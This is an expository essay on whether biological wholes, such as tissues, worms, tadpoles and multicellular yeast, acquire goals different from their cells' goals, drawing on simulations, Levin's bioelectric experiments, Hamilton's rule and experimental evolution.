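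Nobody selected for repair or long life, since no network ran for more than 100 steps during evolution. By the behavioural definition, repair is good evidence that the tissue has a goal. But the energy rewards continued after step 100, so the damaged tissue still had the signal that guided it when it first formed the flag. A harder test would make the rewards stop depending on the pattern once the flag was finished, and then damage the flag.

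*The Evolution of Robust Development and Homeostasis in Artificial Organisms* (Basanta, Miodownik and Baum, 2008) describes simulated three-dimensional organisms that grew from one cell, following 100 rules about when to divide, move or die. Selection favoured organisms that kept the same shape from step 50 to step 150, had a certain ratio of surface to volume, and stayed in one piece and inside the grid. It didn't specify a shape. Seven of 36 runs produced an organism that grew and then kept its shape.

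The experimenters then removed about 5 per cent or more of the cells from organisms of three types. All three closed their wounds within about 30 steps, though they had never been wounded during evolution and had been selected only for stability. A third-generation ancestor of one of them looked similar but couldn't heal. The shape each organism maintained came from its rules. This is a better example of a whole acquiring a target that nobody specified. But the cells have rules instead of goals, so it doesn't show how the goals of cells combine.

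### Late changes in the tissue and in worms

The featured tissue kept changing after it had finished forming the flag. In the run of 1,000 steps, stress rose again at steps 285, 322, 395 and 896 without any outside disturbance. The tissue kept trying to get rid of a few misplaced blue cells, which sometimes took it further from the flag before it returned.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues looked for something similar in planarians, flatworms that can regrow a head. They cut pieces from just in front of the tail and kept them for three days in a drug that blocks a signal needed for regeneration. The pieces healed into headless worms, which biologists had assumed were stable. The team followed 181 of these worms until the worms died.

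Four weeks or more after the cut, 22 per cent of the worms, or about 40, suddenly began to change shape without any new injury. The other 78 per cent only shrank, since a worm without a head can't eat. Of those that changed shape, 61 per cent regained a normal head, 18 per cent split in two and grew a head at the rear wound, and the rest formed outgrowths that never became heads. Most of the changes began between weeks 4 and 10, but a few worms began growing a head as late as week 18.

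The worm finding only weakly supports the simulation. The simulated tissue had nearly the right pattern, drifted away from it and came back, whereas the worms had the wrong pattern for weeks before some of them corrected it. The simulation didn't predict how many worms would change or when, and the experiment didn't test whether anything like the stress signal triggers the change. The paper also cites a separate reference for the finding, so it isn't clear that the prediction came first.

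A simulation can show that certain ingredients are enough to produce a result, but not that living things use them. For example, nine of the ten evolved tissues could make the flag without stress signals and one could not, so seeing an embryo make its stripes wouldn't tell us which method it was using.

### Components that solve a problem nobody set

Can a whole come to pursue something without anyone rewarding it? Watson, Mills and Buckley (2011), in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, describe a network in which this happens. Each unit is in one of two states, +1 or −1, and has a link to other units. Unit i's utility is

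uᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other units j, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the two states. A positive link rewards two units for being in the same state, and a negative link rewards them for being in different ones. Units switch state whenever this raises their own utility, until none can gain by switching.

The units can also adjust their links slowly, and they do this selfishly too. If two units are in the same state, each gains from a stronger link. If they are in different states, each gains from a weaker or more negative one. In both cases the change is

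new wᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ + r sᵢ sⱼ,

where r is a small number. This is Hebb's rule, which neuroscientists use to describe how connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. Here it amounts to habit, because each unit makes whatever it is already doing more rewarding.

Every so often, something outside the network puts all the units in random states, and they settle again. Without these resets, the network would only entrench the first arrangement it reached.

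A network of four units shows how this works. A and B have a link of strength 1, and so do C and D. The four links between the pairs have a strength of only 0.1. For simplicity, the unit with the most to gain always moves first, we break ties at random, and no link can exceed 1. There are 16 possible starting arrangements and two kinds of final one:

| Final arrangement | Utility of each unit | Total | Starts that lead to it |
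|---|---|---|---|
| All four units agree | 1.2 | 4.8 | 14 |
| Each pair agrees, but the pairs differ | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2 |

For example, suppose A, B and C start at +1 and D at −1. D's utility is −1.2 and C's is −0.8. Switching reverses the sign of a unit's utility, so D would gain 2.4 and C only 1.6. D therefore switches first, after which all four agree. But if A and B start at +1 and C and D at −1, no unit switches, because doing so would lower its utility from 0.8 to −0.8.

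If the links change after each reset, with r = 0.01, the weak links rise by 0.01 in 14 of the 16 cases and fall by 0.01 in the other two, so they rise by 0.0075 on average. After about 53 resets, they pass 0.5. A's two weak links to the other pair then together outweigh its link to B, so the split arrangement is no longer stable and all 16 starts end in agreement.

We can measure the effect on each unit using the original links. When the network starts in the split arrangement, the first unit to switch drops from 0.8 to −0.8. Its partner then switches too, and all four units end up at 1.2. Because of the learned links, the first unit switches despite a short-term loss that would have stopped it before. Every unit gains, although none was trying to help the others.

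In a network this small, the order of moves matters. If the units moved in random order, both outcomes would be equally common and the weak links would not tend to rise. Watson and colleagues' units do move in random order, but each has four close partners instead of one. When those partners are evenly divided, the weak links determine the unit's move.

The network had 100 units in 20 groups of five, with links of strength 1 within groups and 0.01 between groups. It had about a million stable arrangements, but only two had the highest total utility. With fixed links, 0.08 per cent of resets ended in one of these two, compared with 95.8 per cent after 150 resets with changing links. The network first reached the highest total utility after an average of 76 resets when the links could change, and 1,010 when they were fixed.

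The network learns the parts of the solution separately and then combines them, rather than just storing the best arrangement it has encountered. Any two groups agree slightly more often than they disagree, so the links between them strengthen, even if all 20 groups have never agreed at once.

### How far this result goes

Nobody rewarded the network for its total utility, and no unit responds to that total, so in this respect the network is a much better example than the flag. But the total is just the sum of the units' utilities, which is Harsanyi's formula with equal weights. The interaction between units explains how the network comes to pursue this sum, but the units' own utilities determine what the sum contains, so the network's goal is about the same things as the units' goals.

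The result also depends on links being symmetric at the start, so that wᵢⱼ equals wⱼᵢ. A unit that gains 1 by switching then raises the total by 2, because its neighbours together gain as much as it does, although some of them may lose. The links between predators and prey aren't symmetric. The learning also can only favour arrangements that are already stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Mutual betrayal is the only stable outcome, so the learning can't lead them to cooperate.

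The learning rate, r, also affects which arrangement the network learns. In the four-unit network, suppose r is 0.2 instead of 0.01. The first reset has a one in eight chance of ending in a split, which lowers the weak links to −0.1. After that, 14 of the 16 starts end in a split, and the network will probably learn the worse arrangement permanently. Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025), in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, make the same point about larger networks. The final arrangement is not guaranteed to be the best one, and whether it is depends on the learning rate and the initial links.

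The units may not need to be agents. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, observe that every earlier version of this model had learning, selection or utility maximisation built in. They replaced the units with simulated weights joined by springs. A spring held under tension slowly lengthens, which corresponds to habit, and occasional shocks correspond to resets. They report that the network gets better at finding very low-energy arrangements, without selection or any reward for the system.

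A network of springs settling down is arguably just a more complicated version of a ball coming to rest in a bowl. Buckley and colleagues consider settling trivial, and reserve the word "adaptation" for a system that finds better solutions with experience. If they are right, the improvement in Watson and colleagues' network comes from the way its links change. That would be evidence for the interaction view, and the goals of the parts would matter less than they first appear to.

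### Measuring both levels at once

None of these simulations measures the goals of the parts and the whole in the same way and then compares them. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen et al., 2025) comes closer. It uses active inference, the theory in which a goal is a prediction that an agent acts to make true. Its agents repeatedly choose between three options, each of which wins or loses with some probability, and together they form a group that plays the same game. The experimenters choose the members' settings, then estimate the group's settings from its choices alone, as they would for a human subject in a psychology experiment.

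Even in this simple case, the group's settings did not simply match its members'. But the comparison covers how consistently an agent picks the option it rates highest, not which outcomes it prefers. Like the simulation of the five countries, the method assumes goals at both levels have the same form, so it couldn't reveal a goal about a new subject.

*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (July 2026) simulates cells that all follow one rule but become different from one another as the tissue grows. Their small fluctuations together hold the tissue in a steady state. The tissue would not stay steady without the differences between cells, which last only because of the tissue around them. This supports the view that interaction matters, but the steady state is closer to a setpoint than to a new kind of want.

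*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the tools for measuring goals are part of the problem. Methods that infer goals from behaviour need precise definitions of "goal" and "agent", and their causal models don't work well beyond toy examples. Methods that look inside a system assume that its goals are stored where a probe can find them. The paper recommends simulations with many agents to find out when goal-directed behaviour appears. But such a simulation could detect a real mismatch only if the whole's estimated goal could include outcomes that appear nowhere in the models of its parts.

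## Experiments on living tissue

Experiments on living tissue are better evidence about where a body's goals come from than the simulation by Pio-Lopez and colleagues, because programmers gave the simulated tissue its target and nobody does that for a worm or a tadpole. Much of this work comes from Tufts University, where Levin has his laboratory.

### Comparing goals by size

In Tufts University's *Frequently Asked Questions* about his laboratory's work, Levin defines an agent as a system that measures something, compares the result with a setpoint, and tries to reduce the difference. He describes each agent by its "cognitive light cone", the outer limit in space and time of the largest goal it can work towards.

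Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, compare a bacterium, which tracks the sugar around it, with a person, who can buy sugar for a cake or work to stabilise food prices over the next century. An agent's reach in space can differ from its reach in time. A honey bee can navigate to distant places, for example, but doesn't look far ahead. (The paper declares that a company interested in biologically inspired AI sponsors research in Levin's laboratory.)

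By this measure, a single cell's goals are tiny, concerning only its own chemistry over micrometres and minutes. Levin claims that cells joined by electrical and chemical signals can pursue a goal as large as a limb. For example, an axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows a lost leg, and the growth stops when the leg is complete. Levin uses the term "target morphology" for the pattern at which growth and remodelling stop.

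A light cone measures how large a goal is, but a reader differs from a white blood cell mainly in what their goals are about. Pezzulo and Levin separately suggest that evolution probably reused the same methods of control in one "problem space" after another, starting with metabolism and moving on to gene activity, body shape, movement and eventually language. That could explain how goals came to be about new things, but they did not test it.

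### How gap junctions could enlarge a goal

Every cell maintains a voltage, called its resting potential, across its outer membrane. Gap junctions let ions and small molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells, so each cell's voltage affects its neighbours' voltages. Levin argues that networks of cells can settle into voltage patterns and hold them, as networks of neurons do. Voltage also affects which genes a cell uses, so a stored pattern could guide what the cells build.

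A simplified example shows how a group of cells could keep a memory that a lone cell would lose. Suppose each cell drifts to either −60 or −20 millivolts, whichever is closer. Ten cells are at −60 when a disturbance pushes one of them to −30. On its own, that cell would drift to −20 and stay there. If gap junctions let the ten cells even out their voltages first, they all reach −57 and then return to −60.

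The group in this example still holds only a voltage. To produce anatomy, the tissue has to respond to voltages by building particular structures, and Levin describes three ways it does so. Sometimes the voltage pattern resembles the finished structure, as in the "electric face" of a frog embryo. Sometimes it determines which organ grows where without resembling either organ, as with a flatworm's head and tail. Sometimes it is a simple trigger that contains almost no detail about the structure but causes the tissue to build whatever belongs in that place. Levin says biologists still poorly understand how tissues interpret these patterns.

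### Worms that regrow two heads

The best evidence for a rewritable target comes from planarians. In 2017, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off worms from a single clonal strain and put the trunks in octanol, a drug that blocks gap junctions (*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*). After three days they moved the trunks to spring water, and three weeks after the cut they counted the heads. About 25 per cent of the trunks had grown a head at each end, 72 per cent looked normal, and the rest had no eyes.

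The experimenters then cut the worms again:

| Worms before the cut | Treatment after the cut | Share that grew two heads | Number of worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100% | 100 |
| Normal-looking, once treated with octanol | Plain water | 23% | 155 |
| Normal-looking, once treated with octanol | Octanol again | 24.5% | 439 |

Octanol leaves a worm's tissues within a day, yet two-headed worms kept regrowing two heads when cut repeatedly over months. Even more surprisingly, some treated worms that looked normal grew two heads when cut again in plain water, which untreated trunks of this size never do. Biologists would usually assume that the drug had failed to affect these worms. If a quarter of the one-headed worms switch to two heads at each cutting, about 32 per cent of the lineages will still have one head after four rounds.

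Durant and colleagues looked for a hidden difference in the normal-looking worms. The head and tail genetic markers they tested were normal, and so was the distribution of dividing stem cells. But a voltage-sensitive dye revealed a second depolarised region at the tail end of the treated worms. In an untreated worm, only the cells near the head are depolarised, which means their insides are less negative than those of cells near the tail.

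The dye reveals only about the outermost 50 micrometres, and the measurements focused on worms that later grew two heads. The measurements therefore don't establish whether the voltage pattern distinguishes those worms from the ones that regrew one head. Durant and colleagues also acknowledge that later studies might find genetic differences they missed.

A stronger test is to change the voltage and see whether the body changes too. The experimenters cut two-headed worms and treated them with SCH-28080, a drug that makes the insides of cells more negative. Of the 102 treated worms, 34 per cent regrew a single head and kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 controls, which received only the solvent, regrew two heads. When the experimenters cut normal-looking worms and gave them the same drug, only 1 per cent grew two heads.

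Levin's laboratory says the worm's tissue has the goal of rebuilding a certain body plan, and that octanol can change this goal. On his account, a cell's own goals are things like a suitable energy level or internal chemistry. If he is right, octanol changed the goal of the whole by changing how the cells communicate, without changing their genes. Octanol might have other effects, but silencing three of the genes that planarians use to make gap junctions also produces two heads. This is among the best evidence for the view that a whole's goal comes from how its parts interact. However, the gap junctions presumably work again once the drug has gone, so the lasting change seems to be in the network's state and not its wiring.

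It is less clear that the worm has a goal of being two-headed. A trunk has two wounds, and each has to become a head or a tail. If a wound near depolarised cells becomes a head, a worm that is depolarised at both ends will grow two heads, even if nothing in it represents a two-headed body. The experiment would then have selected between two structures that the worm could already build.

Other observations suggest that tissue can store more than a choice between a head and a tail. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes another planarian species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, which regrew heads shaped like those of other species after octanol treatment, although its genes hadn't changed. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* reports that a wound to a deer's antler can cause an extra branch to grow at the same place in later years,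 after the deer has shed the wounded antlers. Cells in the scalp seem to retain a record of the wound's position for months. In both cases, however, the changes are variations on a structure that the animal already grows.

### Tadpoles that correct their faces

If a tissue has an anatomical goal, it should reach it from unusual starting points. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) reported in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole* that frog tadpoles can do this. They interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions out of cells, which gave the tadpoles a range of facial defects. Some defects became less severe before the tadpoles began turning into frogs. *Bioelectric networks* describes facial organs that move along new paths and by different distances until they form a normal frog face. It ascribes the goal of reaching that arrangement to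 the tissue, whose cells have only local goals that don't involve a face.

Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues found limits to this ability in a larger set of experiments, reported in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019). They caused facial defects with three drugs or with a molecule that blocks a gene needed to make cartilage, then scored the cartilage at an early and a later tadpole stage.

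| Treatment | Cartilage counted | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Severely malformed | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severely malformed | 24% | 12% |
| Gene-blocking molecule | Malformed | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551 | Severely malformed or missing | 90–98% | 90–98% |

At most 10 per cent of untreated tadpoles had moderate or severe malformations at any stage. Pinet and colleagues also measured angles and proportions, which don't change just because a head gets bigger. In tadpoles treated with thioridazine, the average angle between the nostrils and the midline was initially more than 10 degrees from normal, but later it was less than 3 degrees from normal.

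ICI 118,551 left some tadpoles without certain pieces of cartilage. Since these tadpoles didn't grow the missing pieces later, Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles at this age can reshape cartilage but can't grow it where there is none. This limit seemed to explain which defects would last.

In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) found that tadpoles don't always correct craniofacial defects as they develop. They compared tadpoles exposed to thioridazine with tadpoles exposed to ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. In the thioridazine group, the eyes and mouths became normal, although parts of the lower jaw were still slightly unusual. In the ivermectin group, the defects persisted or got worse. The eyes looked normal at the early stage but became abnormal later, and one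 jaw measurement worsened in every animal. The two groups also had different patterns of nerves, so the nervous system may be involved in the correction.

Ordinary growth might be enough for the tadpoles to recover, without anything that compares their faces with a target. If new tissue grows in normal proportions, an early defect becomes a smaller part of a larger head, even if nothing detects it. Ivermectin might prevent recovery by disturbing growth itself. Pinet and colleagues also found that a tadpole with two misshapen eyes could improve greatly in one and not the other, which fits separate local processes better than a single process that corrects the whole face.

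The failures don't refute the claim that the tissue has a goal, since a mouse can want cheese and fail to reach it. But the claim has to predict which defects will last. If we treat every recovery as pursuit of a goal and every failure as a limit on the tissue's competence, no experiment could provide evidence against the claim.

### Kidney tubes made from larger cells

The planarian experiments changed how cells communicate. A much older paper, *Maintenance of Normal Structure in Heteroploid Salamander Larvae* (Fankhauser, 1945), describes salamanders whose cells themselves differ because they have unusual numbers of chromosome sets. Salamanders with more sets have larger cells, but their bodies and organs stay about the same size.

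The kidney tubes are the best-known example. According to *What determines cell size?*, five or six cells surround the tube in a normal animal, which has two sets of chromosomes, but only two cells surround it in an animal with five sets. *Origins of cellular geometry* gives three to five cells for the normal animal and one to three for the animal with five sets. In the most extreme case, a single cell folds to make the whole tube. Pezzulo and Levin give eight to ten cells for the normal animal. In all three accounts, fewer, larger cells form a tube of the usual shape.

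Pezzulo and Levin treat the tube's form as the tissue's goal. Several cells normally cooperate to form the tube, but one huge cell can form it by bending. The cells' own goals would concern their internal condition, not the form of a tube. Under the behavioural definition, this is promising evidence that the tissue has a goal, because it reaches the same result in a different way.

Developmental biologists have a simpler explanation for the constant size, in which nothing has to measure the structure or correct its length. *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster*, a 2025 article, attributes the constant size to morphogens, the chemicals in Wolpert's French flag problem. Suppose a morphogen's concentration halves every 70 micrometres from its source, and cells build a structure wherever the concentration is above half its level at the source. The structure will be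 70 micrometres long whether it is made of seven cells that are each 10 micrometres wide or five that are each 14, because its length depends on how the chemical spreads, not on the size of the cells.

Morphogens explain the shape of the cells less well. If a cell with five sets of chromosomes has 2.5 times the volume of a normal one and the same proportions, it is about 1.36 times as wide, so about four such cells would go round the tube. Only two are needed because the cells become flatter and more curved. *Origins of cellular geometry* says that nobody has explored the mechanism behind this change of shape.

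Other tissues also stay roughly the same size when the number or size of their cells changes. *Growth and size control during development* describes experiments on fruit flies in which the number of cells in the developing wing varied four- to fivefold while the wing's final size hardly changed. This rules out the idea that the tissue stops growing after a fixed number of cell divisions. *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus*, a 2026 study, describes frogs with three sets of chromosomes that had larger but fewer neurons. Their brains were slightly larger than normal, so having fewer neurons only partly offset the neurons' larger size. The study does not establish whether the frogs sense the size of their brains or whether larger cells just divide less often.

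### Tumours and cells freed from the body

If electrical connections enlarge cells' goals, breaking them should make the goals smaller again. A cell disconnected from the network would stop working towards a healthy organ and go back to pursuing its own survival and growth, perhaps by dividing without regard for the tissue. This could explain some tumours. Levin's review *Endogenous bioelectrical networks store non genetic patterning information during development and regeneration* cites experiments that link resting potentials to the formation of tumours and to the changes that let tumour cells spread.

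A cell's voltage affects whether it divides, dies or specialises, so changing the voltage could cause or suppress a tumour-like growth without changing the size of any agent's goal. A more specific test would restore a tumour cell's gap junctions without directly altering its voltage. Levin's theory would gain more support if the cell then helped to rebuild normal tissue than if it only stopped dividing.

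Levin's group has also removed skin cells from frog embryos and let them assemble on their own. The cells form small bodies called Xenobots, which move around. No frog's ancestors lived as Xenobots, so selection can't have favoured pursuing a particular goal in this form. If Xenobots did have a goal of their own, it would be evidence that cells can form a whole with a new goal that wasn't selected for.

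To show that a Xenobot has a goal beyond those of its cells, we would need to find a place, shape or condition to which it returns by different routes when something disturbs it. Movement isn't enough, because the skin of a frog embryo has tiny beating hairs that normally sweep fluid across it, so we would expect a loose ball of that skin to move. Levin uses Xenobots to explore what cells with normal genes can do in unfamiliar surroundings, which is a good reason to study them even if they turn out to have no such goal.

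### Goals or ordinary feedback

A biologist can try to explain each of these results without referring to goals. For example, in *A comparative analysis of planarian regeneration specificity*, Cleland and colleagues compare two planarian species, one of which grows two heads by mistake more often than the other. They link the difference to *notum*, a gene that becomes active after a cut and blocks Wnt, a signal that helps to specify tails. In the more error-prone species, *notum* is active more equally at the front and back wounds. This explains why a worm might grow a head at the wrong end in terms of interactions between molecules alone.

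Levin's laboratory also uses mechanisms of this kind. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* tests the idea that nerve cords influence where heads grow by carrying signals in a particular direction. The experimenters made L-shaped cuts in some fragments to move the nerves and see whether the outcome changed. A system can have both a goal and a mechanism, as a thermostat does.

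Levin agrees that there is always a physical explanation, but argues that it may not help anyone find the next useful intervention. Someone could list a cell's ion channels without learning which ones to target, just as they could describe every key a programmer presses without learning how to write a program. Levin reports that different channels and different ions can produce the same anatomical change if they produce the same voltage, so the voltage pattern is a better guide than the molecules.

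*Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) makes a related argument using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. We can easily watch a glider by running the rules, but there is no obvious way to work out which change to the rules would make it travel at a different angle. If a system has a setpoint, we can instead change the setpoint, and the system will adjust itself to reach it. Levin thinks evolution has the same advantage, because it can adjust signals between capable cells instead of specifying every detail of the body.

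The drug reset the two-headed worms as predicted, but it isn't clear that the prediction required the idea of goals. Earlier work had already shown that this drug suppresses head formation in cut planarians, so the rule "more negative cells make fewer heads" would have suggested the same treatment. The discovery about normal-looking worms is better evidence for Levin's view. The experimenters had a reason to cut apparently unaffected animals again because they asked what a worm is prepared to build, and not only what it looks like now. Someone who thought in terms of a hidden physical state could have asked the same question, but other laboratories had treated such worms as unaffected.

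Pezzulo and Levin use "goal" to mean only a preferred state towards which a system moves, and anyone who accepts that anatomy involves feedback could accept that. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the word "goal" makes it sound. It is harder to establish whether a particular tissue compares its current form with a target, or whether its usual processes just happen to produce the same form. Recent work has not settled this question. Jones and colleagues still don't know how tadpoles detect a facial defect, and the 2026 frog study did not determine whether anything detects the size of the brain.

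There is also a dispute about which level has the goal. The May 2026 paper on levels of biological organization argues against white blood cells having goals. The same argument counts against a kidney tube or a tadpole's face having goals, since neither can live on its own. A planarian can live on its own and reproduces by splitting in two, so on this view the worm may have the goal of restoring its body, but its tissues are parts of the mechanism that achieves it.

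### How different anatomical goals are from cellular ones

Having one head and having eyes in the right places are goals that concern relationships between many cells, so a single cell can't seek them for itself. They aren't just larger versions of a cell's goal of keeping its own chemistry steady. If we accept that the worm has an anatomical goal, that goal differs from its cells' goals much more than 22 degrees differs from the setpoints of two thermostats.

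It is also difficult to calculate a worm's goal from the goals of its parts. Two neighbouring pieces of one worm, with the same genes and the same treatment, can regrow different bodies. Even if the cells at one end have acquired a different voltage setpoint and therefore different goals, as a defender of weighted sums could argue, a list of setpoints wouldn't tell us that one pattern leads to a head and another to a tail. We would also need to know how planarian cells respond to voltage, and those responses have a long evolutionary history.

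Evolutionary history limits how new these goals are. Octanol can make a worm grow a head where its tail should be, and can even change the head's shape, but the cells still use developmental programs that evolution had already produced. The anatomical goals in these experiments also all concern the body itself, unlike a reader's preference for one novel over another, which concerns something outside the body.

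## How natural selection aligns cells with the organism

The developmental programs in planarian and tadpole cells came from natural selection, which also made those cells unusually cooperative. The distant ancestors of animal cells lived alone, and each divided when it could. But most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants that outlive the animal. In humans, only eggs and sperm have a chance of surviving the body's death (The New York Times, 2012), and a mature neutrophil can't divide at all. Why would selection produce cells like that?

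### When helping pays

What matters to selection is how many copies of a gene reach later generations, whichever cells carry them. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene that makes its carrier help others will spread. The condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and b is the number of extra offspring the recipients have because of its help. The relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipients are than random members of the population to carry the same gene as the helper. It is 1 for members of a clone, a half for full siblings and 0 for unrelated individuals.

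Suppose a cell gives up 2 offspring so that its neighbours have 3 more. If they are all one clone, relatedness times benefit (rb) is 3, which is more than 2, so the gene for this behaviour spreads. If the neighbours are only as closely related as full siblings, rb is 1.5 and the gene declines. If they are unrelated, no benefit to them is large enough for the gene to spread. The cell doesn't need to know any of this or have any goal concerning its relatives.

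### How bodies keep relatedness high and cheating low

Most animals grow from a single fertilised egg. This single-cell bottleneck makes the relatedness between a body's cells almost exactly 1. If ten unrelated cells founded a body and contributed equally to it, two cells picked at random would descend from the same founder a tenth of the time, so their relatedness would be 0.1. Natural selection would then favour a cell helping the others only if this added more than ten times as much to their reproduction as it took away from the helper's.

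Even with a bottleneck, cells can mutate as the body grows. Some mutants, which biologists call cheats, may divide faster while contributing less. But a cheat that gets into an egg can't go on exploiting cooperative cells, because every cell in the resulting body inherits the mutation. If cheating damages bodies, a body made entirely of cheats should do badly.

Most cheating cells cannot pass their mutations to the animal's offspring, because many animals keep their reproductive cells, the germline, separate from the rest of the body, the soma. The biologist Richard Lenski explains in National Geographic's *How I became we, which became I again* that somatic cells die with the body, while germline cells can have descendants indefinitely. A mutant skin cell may multiply for years, but its lineage ends when the animal dies. Selection among skin cells therefore starts again in each new body.

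Bodies also have ways of suppressing conflict directly. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, lists three:

- **Fair meiosis.** When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each of its two copies of a gene normally has an equal chance of being included.
- **Inheritance from one parent.** Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy and have genes of their own, usually come only from the mother, so lineages from two parents don't compete inside one cell.
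- **Programmed cell death.** Cells can destroy themselves, which removes some that might otherwise multiply at the body's expense.

Insect colonies have a similar practice, which biologists call policing. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, so the colony mostly raises the queen's offspring.

### Unity of purpose

Biologists often describe animals as if they were pursuing reproductive success. They might say, for example, that a female rat kills malformed pups because she doesn't want to waste resources on them. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that such descriptions make sense only if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and reproducing).

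Okasha bases the idea on what we expect of people. A person's goals have to be mostly consistent, and their actions have to mostly further those goals. If either condition fails badly enough, we can no longer say what the person is trying to do. The equivalent for an organism is that the genes behind its traits all benefit from the same outcomes, which requires little conflict within the genome and little manipulation by parasites.

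An ant infected with a certain liver fluke fails this test. It forages normally, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist would misunderstand the infected ant if they treated all its behavior as serving one goal.

The view that the whole's goal is a function of the parts' goals works well when all the genes benefit from the same outcomes. If each gene has the same chance of reaching each offspring, anything that increases how many offspring the organism has benefits all the genes in proportion. In Harsanyi's terms, the components have the same utility function, so any set of positive weights gives the same composite. Okasha considers organisms the main examples of biological agents, ahead of genes and groups, because they usually have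 this unity, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

However, "goal" has a weaker meaning here than in earlier sections. Okasha thinks a honeybee that eats an egg doesn't really want anything, and that talk of its goals refers to what the behaviour evolved to do. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a forum summary of a 2023 paper by Okasha, notes that treating organisms as if they were agents leaves open whether they are. An organism with perfect unity of purpose might contain nothing that steers towards fitness, just many traits that promote it.

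### Evolving a simple body in the laboratory

In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues used selection to turn single-celled yeast into simple multicellular organisms. They grew ten populations of baker's yeast in tubes of liquid. Each day they let the yeast settle for 45 minutes, then moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to a fresh tube. After a week, they replaced the settling with a brief spin in a centrifuge. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so both methods favoured yeast that formed clusters.

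After 60 transfers, branching clusters that resemble snowflakes dominated all ten populations. The clusters formed because each new cell stayed attached to its mother cell after dividing, not because separate cells came together. They were 34 per cent fitter than single cells under this selection, and apparently about 10 per cent less fit without it. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports a similar experiment with a distantly related yeast, which produced clusters in all ten populations within about 70 generations.

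The snowflakes reproduce when a branch breaks off. Although the branch contains many cells, they all descend from the cell at its base. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* points out that this branching geometry puts each new cluster through a single-cell bottleneck, so the cells in a cluster are usually clones without any special adaptation against cheating. The branching shape can result from one mutation, the loss of a gene called *ACE2*.

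Some cells also began to die in a way that may help the cluster. In one population, offspring clusters were about 40 per cent of their parents' size after 14 transfers, but less than 20 per cent after 60, when more cells were dying. Dead cells seem to act as weak points where small branches can break off, which lets a large cluster produce more offspring. When the experimenters used acetate to raise the proportion of dying cells in the earlier strain from 0.2 to 2.7 per cent, its offspring also became smaller relative to their parents. Under Hamilton's rule, selection could favour such deaths in a clone, where r is 1, if the other cells gain more descendants than the dying cell loses.

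In 2018 Ratcliff's group began a much longer experiment, which they intend to run for decades. Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, report the first 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. They started with yeast that lacked *ACE2* and kept selecting for faster sinking. All five populations that grew without using oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye:

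| Measure | Ancestor | After 600 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average cluster radius | 16 micrometres | 434 micrometres |
| Cells per cluster | About 100 | About 450,000 |
| Cell length divided by width | About 1.2 | About 2.7 |
| Toughness (joules per cubic metre) | As low as 8.9 | Over 600,000 |

The radius increased 27-fold, so the volume increased about 20,000-fold. The toughness figures come from one of the five populations. Its clusters went from weaker than gelatin to about as tough as wood. The ten populations that could use oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because cells deep inside a large cluster would get too little oxygen.

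The cluster's new properties came from changes in its cells. At first, longer cells left more space inside the cluster, which reduced the strain that breaks it apart. Later, the long branches became tangled, so the cluster could hold together even when some of the bonds between its cells broke. Bozdag and colleagues reproduced the change by deleting genes that affect cell shape and the strength of those bonds. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits*, a later study from the same experiment, found that the large clusters make less Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold.

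Groups that don't grow this way can also respond to selection. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compared snowflakes with floc, which is yeast whose separate cells stick together. Over 24 weeks of selection for sinking, the floc's settling speed increased 12-fold and the snowflakes' only 1.3-fold. But a clump of floc can contain competing lineages, so we expect cells that sacrifice themselves to evolve less easily in floc than in snowflakes.

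### Did the clusters gain a goal?

The clusters gained traits of their own, such as size and how tangled they were, that nobody can measure by looking at one cell. Bozdag and colleagues conclude that selection was acting on whole clusters, and the evidence supports this, since the clusters sank, survived and reproduced as units.

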